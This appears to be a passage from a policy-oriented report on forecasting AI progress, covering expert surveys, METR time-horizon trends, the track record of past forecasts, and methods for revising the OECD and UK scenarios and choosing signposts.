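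These dates assume that AGI happens at all, so the overall chances are lower. Multiplying the 80% chance that it ever happens by the 25% chance that, if it does, it happens by 2039 gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until some time after 2050. This calculation is approximate, because it combines medians from separate answers, but it puts the experts' chance of AGI by 2030 well below 20%.

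*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a planner who knew which expert to trust would still face much of the uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

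Their separate methods give dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The February date comes from the group's main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

For AI near the top of the UK scale by 2030, published estimates thus range from well below 20% to 65% or more.

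### Why the wording of a milestone matters

Part of that gap comes from the questions.

| Milestone | Who answered | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers preferred to the best human ones | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2030 |
| The same | LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2028 |
| AGI, if most panellists ever agree that it exists | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
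| Machines better at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| All occupations fully automatable | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts, the research group behind it, defines the first milestone as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. The second is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. People asked about whole occupations may think of obstacles that don't occur to them when asked about tasks.

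Other gaps are easier to explain. The AI Futures Project's milestone concerns one kind of work inside one company, while LEAP's milestone covers every desk job, limits the cost and requires a majority of the panel to recognise the result. LEAP's members also answered about half a year before METR reported on Anthropic.

A percentage in a survey answer can measure something other than a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on LEAP's first results after readers found an error in the framing of one question, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question offered three scenarios for 2030 and asked people to predict what share of the panel would later choose each one. Someone certain that 60% of panellists would choose the moderate scenario should answer 60%, despite being sure that it will be the most common choice.

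### How past forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

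The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in its 2022 tournament of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, and superforecasters did so more than experts did. The first row of the next table shows the two groups' odds for a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

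| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
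| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Todd gave the outcome in the last row a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most of the other medians were also fairly close, though the one for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

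Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

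The worst forecasting errors are concentrated in mathematics and programming, so they aren't independent. If AI improves unexpectedly fast at tasks whose answers can be checked, forecasts for several benchmarks will be wrong at once. The forecasting record is good evidence that people underestimated progress on such tasks, but much weaker evidence about progress in nursing or policy advice.

### Shifting the next estimate or widening it

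A forecaster who knows why past errors ran in one direction has good reason to shift the next estimate. Todd identifies two causes of such errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026, and METR's September figure of about 40 hours had already reached the top of Cotra's main range, with three months left in the year. Todd had also misread benchmark curves, on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd says that correcting both mistakes made later forecasts more accurate.

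Adjusting a forecast without a known cause can easily move it the wrong way. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's modelled date for full coding automation back by three to five years. An important reason was a lower estimate of the speed-up from AI before full automation, the stage at which METR's assessment later found a large effect. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader who had treated the December revision as the start of a pattern would have moved their own forecast later, when the next revision was earlier.

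Widening a forecast allows for causes nobody has identified. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, one member thought the model's 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. That change moves probability only to later dates. Since so many recent forecasts underestimated the speed of progress, a writer should give more probability to earlier dates as well.

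Forecasters should also avoid correcting the same error twice. A trajectory that starts from METR's September horizon and uses its 3.6-month doubling time already includes the surprises of 2025 and 2026, but LEAP's spring answers don't. METR's May estimates for Claude Mythos Preview were 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. At the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean almost eight hours at 80%, a level the median expert expected only by 2030. There is a strong case for moving that date earlier, but a weaker one for moving the AGI date by the same amount, because AGI depends on many kinds of work that the benchmark doesn't measure.

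### No probabilities, rough ranges or conditional statements

Leaving out probabilities suits workshops that test whether a plan works in every scenario. A hospital, for example, needs a way to keep working when its AI system fails, whether the chance of failure is 2% or 20%. The scenario set should still include a note that the scenarios are not equally likely and a list of those that mark the extremes.

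Rough probability ranges suit spending decisions. If a £10 million precaution would prevent a £200 million loss, it pays for itself when the chance of that loss is above 5%. A finance ministry that puts the chance at 10–50% can go ahead without narrowing the range. The range should come with the question, the date and the names of the forecasters. Averaging LEAP's figure with the AI Futures Project's would hide their disagreement and mix two different milestones.

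Conditional statements suit users who can observe or influence the condition, such as a ministry that approves data centres. They also help when colleagues disagree about how likely the condition is, because each can still accept the statement.

Take the condition "if chip growth halves". The AI Futures Project's August update includes a simple model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

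months needed = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full coding automation in May 2028.

Suppose that growth in the leading companies' compute halves on a logarithmic scale from January 2027, from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold. If uplift slows in proportion, its doubling time rises to 10 months and the central estimate for full coding automation moves from May 2028 to October 2029. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the doubling time rises only to about 7 months and the estimate moves to the end of 2028. The scenario set would then include this statement: "If compute growth halves from January 2027, the central estimate for full coding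 automation at AI companies moves from May 2028 to between the end of 2028 and October 2029."

The statement also has to give the assumed starting uplift. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible figure, and starting there would add 23 months even without a chip shortage, a longer delay than halving compute growth causes in either calculation. A department deciding how long a programming contract should last would therefore learn more from a good measurement of today's uplift than from an argument about the odds of a chip shortage.

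## Checking the scenarios against events and revising them

Progress Stalls, the lowest of the four OECD cases, was out of date before it was published. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and, in this case, put AI at four-hour software tasks in mid-2030. On 19 December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a 50% time horizon of about five hours. When the OECD paper came out in February 2026, METR's estimate for a leading model was about 12 hours.

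The evidence became conclusive a little later. The 12-hour estimate had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, all of it above four hours. But METR had meanwhile changed its tasks and raised its figure for GPT-5, the model Hobbs and colleagues had used to calculate their plateau. Doubling the new figure gives a plateau of 7.1 hours, which falls inside the 12-hour estimate's interval. The interval for METR's May estimate of Claude Mythos Preview started at 8.5 hours, so by then AI had passed the plateau on either calculation.

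In Progress Stalls, AI can do only some university-level mathematics and loses track of long tasks, and neither is true any longer. But the scenario's descriptions of memory and robots still fit most systems in December 2026. Memory amounts to notes and a long record to reread, and robots need simple tasks, controlled settings or extensive training for a particular job.

Progress could also still stall, but at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to the speed of airliners, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Someone who predicted in 1945 that airliners would stop getting faster would have been right eventually, but their estimate of the limit would have been far too low if they had based it on that year's speed.

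### Why a low floor ages fastest

If the time horizon keeps doubling every d months, it will pass a scenario's figure after:

months = d × log₂(F/H)

The horizon in the Progress Stalls scenario was twice the horizon AI had reached at the time. At the seven-month doubling time that Hobbs and colleagues used, AI would reach the scenario's horizon in seven months, four of which had passed by the time the paper came out. At the recent doubling time, it would have taken only 3.6 months.

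The next scenario up, Progress Slows, also looks too slow. It put the time horizon in mid-2030 at about 58 hours, 25 times GPT-5's, which should have taken almost three years to reach. METR's September estimate was about 40 hours, and at the recent growth rate the horizon would have passed 58 hours in November 2026.

Because the record horizon can only rise, AI progress can rule out a low case at any time, but a high case remains possible until too few years are left to reach it.

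### The UK scenarios

The descriptions in the Government Office for Science's first set of scenarios were already 17 months old when they were published, and AI agents are now well above the lowest point on its capability axis.

In one scenario, a chip shortage led open-source researchers to build autonomous agents by the late 2020s. Capable agents did arrive, at the early end of that period, but not because of a shortage. The best ones came from the companies with the most chips, so a planner who had watched only for a shortage would have missed them.

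For the 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science reviewed its critical uncertainties and kept them largely unchanged, but rewrote all the evidence and every scenario. It also avoided describing particular models and focused on what people would still do better than AI in 2030. This keeps the text current for longer, though it still needs checking sentence by sentence.

Some of the best new evidence comes from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. As of November, agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says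 agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results vary a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

The 46% figure suggests that OpenAI's in-house 50% horizon is about three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. In ordinary work of this kind, AI hasn't yet reached the days-long tasks in the UK's lowest trajectory.

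| Claim in the lowest 2026 trajectory | Evidence up to December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI is "limited at producing novel insights" | An internal Claude model found a 3-SAT algorithm without human input, but two other models failed to match a human training method | Out of date where a computer can check the answer |
| AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it | People still direct the research at OpenAI | Holds |
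| AI needs people to step in from time to time | Agents fail more than half of two- to four-hour research tasks, according to The Rundown AI | Holds |
| AI doesn't retain skills it learns after deployment | The best agent finished 23.3% of the tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* | Probably holds |
| Robots do repetitive work in controlled settings | Driverless taxis work on city streets, but general-purpose robots remain weak | Holds, except for driverless cars |
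| People are better at negotiating and building relationships | Few tests cover these skills | Unknown |

The first claim could be revised to "AI finds proofs and algorithms that a computer can check, but is much weaker at choosing and judging research." Even this version may stop being true before 2030. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

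The last row has a different problem, because nobody can test its claim. Events will never show that the claim is out of date, so planners can't use it as a warning.

### Choosing signposts

A signpost is an observable measure, chosen in advance, that shows whether events are moving towards one scenario or another. The Government Office for Science asks users of its scenarios how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure.

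The measure has to take different values in the scenarios being compared. METR's doubling time can't distinguish Slow Burn from Open Frontier, because progress slows in both. The price of renting a chip could distinguish them, because a chip shortage limits the use of advanced models in Open Frontier, while users in Slow Burn have enough chips.

The next step is to record a baseline with its date, its interval and the version of the test. The version matters because earlier models may not be retested when a test changes. When METR moved to a new task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A team that wants to compare 2026 with 2029 should therefore save the raw results now.

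The team then sets a threshold and writes down what it will do if the measure crosses it. Doing this beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Possible limit | Measure | Source | Threshold | What crossing it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yearly growth in the computing capacity sold each quarter | Epoch AI | Below 1.5-fold for four quarters | Recalculate trajectories with slower compute growth |
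| Power | Capacity of the largest connected site | Epoch AI's satellite and permit data | No site at 2 GW by the end of 2028 | Power or construction is delaying the largest training runs |
| Training tasks | Price of a typical task, divided by the cost of the compute used on it | Interviews with developers and task makers | Above 1 for two years | Tasks may be limiting reinforcement learning; check the domains with few good graders first |
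| Algorithms | Yearly efficiency gain, estimated by the same method each time | Epoch AI and academic studies | A fall from threefold to 1.7-fold, in two studies | Progress is slowing in most domains |
| Overall pace | Doubling time of the horizon over 12 months, on one task suite | METR | Above 7 months or below 2.5 | A slow or a fast trajectory has become more plausible |
| AI doing AI research | Speed-up in overall progress | METR's assessments and company data | At least threefold at two companies, without faster compute growth | The fastest trajectory has become more plausible |
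| Open-ended work | Share of AI's work that experts would use, graded blind alongside people's | Kinniment and colleagues; Epoch AI | As high as people's in two separate tests | Gains are carrying over from checkable tasks; raise the scores that depend on judgement |
| Lasting learning | Results of an experienced agent compared with a fresh copy | A longer version of *Continual Learning Exam* | A clear lead that lasts for weeks | Raise the score for knowledge and learning |

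The chip threshold is roughly the growth that analysts' spending forecasts imply for 2028. The 1.7-fold figure for algorithms is half of a threefold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The power threshold allows for a delay of about six months at Microsoft's Fairwater site, which is due to pass 2 GW in mid-2028.

For training tasks, the ratio is better than the price alone, because longer tasks will cost more to build even if supply is plentiful. This is the weakest signpost in the table because it depends on interviews and nobody publishes a regular series of prices.

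The pace thresholds allow for measurement error. Over a year, a 3.6-month doubling time gives 3.3 doublings. If one of the two horizons is wrong by a factor of two, the calculated doubling time could be from 2.8 to 5.1 months, still within the thresholds. Over three months, the same error could make the doubling time look like 1.6 months or make AI appear to be getting worse.

A faster pace of research is harder to interpret. Davidson regards METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A threefold speed-up is at the top of the range he expects from full automation alone. To show that gains in research speed are leading to further gains, a team would need repeated assessments in which the speed-up kept rising while compute grew no faster.

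Planners need to check published trends before using them as thresholds. The Government Office for Science gives a ten-month doubling time for the performance of leading chip clusters, and says that by 2028 they could be up to 20 times as powerful as today's. But at that rate, performance would increase only eightfold from June 2026 to the end of 2028, and would not reach 20-fold until early 2030. A planner who used the 20-fold figure as the threshold for 2028 would therefore report a slowdown even if the trend had held steady.

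At the recent pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a team should check it every quarter. Checking chips and power twice a year is enough.

### False alarms

A small correction or a different start date can change an estimate considerably. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake two weeks later and lowered the figure to 12. The Government Office for Science cites a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or one doubling every 3.1 months. GPT-4 had already reached 4 minutes in March 2023, and counting from then gives one doubling every 4.7 months.

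A gap in the data can look like a stall in AI progress. In August 2026, the newest entry in METR's log was still from 8 May. AI was still improving, but METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. METR also warns that it doesn't test every leading model, and that results can appear well after a model's release.

Saturated tests can also make a forecast look out of date too early. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a narrower ability, the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra then scored so close to the maximum that they could only place it between 8 minutes and an hour. The whole range is above the 2028 forecast, so the model has probably passed that level already. The 2030 forecast falls inside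 the range, so a scenario writer should wait for a harder test before calling it out of date.

A company's own success rate can hide progress if its staff keep giving agents harder work. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, which could partly explain why Naam found such slow growth in the company's in-house horizon. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, according to Naam, so a signpost based on these figures currently covers only part of the industry.

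A break in one of three measures is a reason to investigate, but not to revise a scenario. OpenAI's perplexity figures recently broke from their earlier trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and another index, the MCI, did not. METR suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed its note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

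Results from unreleased models are the hardest to judge. Mowshowitz says METR's report on Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress, and puts the reported speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Yet outsiders can't check most of the evidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused the gain.

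How long to wait for confirmation depends on how much harm a late response would do. A labour ministry can add a note to its scenarios and wait until employers can buy a model with similar abilities. A cybersecurity agency should start testing its plans against the result straight away, because an attacker might get such a model before the evidence is public.

### Changing the text, the scale or the whole set

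If an event contradicts a sentence in a scenario but leaves the scenario's level and cause intact, only the text needs to change. For example, AI now finds new algorithms, which contradicts the UK's claim about novel insights, but Slow Burn can still have scarce compute, weak lasting learning and AI that needs regular help. A team can make changes like this at any quarterly check.

A scale of scenarios has to move up once AI has passed the lowest one, as has happened with the OECD's. Its lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, keeps all nine capability scores at their late-2024 levels, but AI has since improved in at least language and problem solving. Editing a few sentences wouldn't make that scenario plausible.

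A new stall case should have a start date instead of a fixed time horizon. If progress stops at the start of 2028, for example, the floor is whatever AI can do by then. On METR's tasks, that would be a time horizon of about 180 hours if it doubles every seven months, or 720 hours at the recent pace. The team can update this estimate as new measurements arrive, and the case fails only if AI is still improving after the start date.

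High cases need a cutoff date. Take-Off reaches its top level in 2029 and depends on AI first automating AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If no company has one by the end of 2028, the team should move Take-Off to a later date or drop it from the 2030 scenarios.

Rebuilding the set makes sense when its critical uncertainties no longer fit the question. If AI fully automated AI research in 2027, a scale that started with AI as a research assistant would be little use. If the US passed a law that let it block risky training, the UK set would have no scenario for the result, and the team would have to go back to the list of uncertainties. The set also needs rebuilding if two scenarios come to describe much the same future.

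Each version of the scenarios needs a number, a date and a list of what changed, because other teams will have built on the old one. The Department of Health and Social Care has already extended three of the UK scenarios. If a new method let AI retain what it learns in 2028, the department would have to find every plan that relied on AI forgetting what it learned about a patient.
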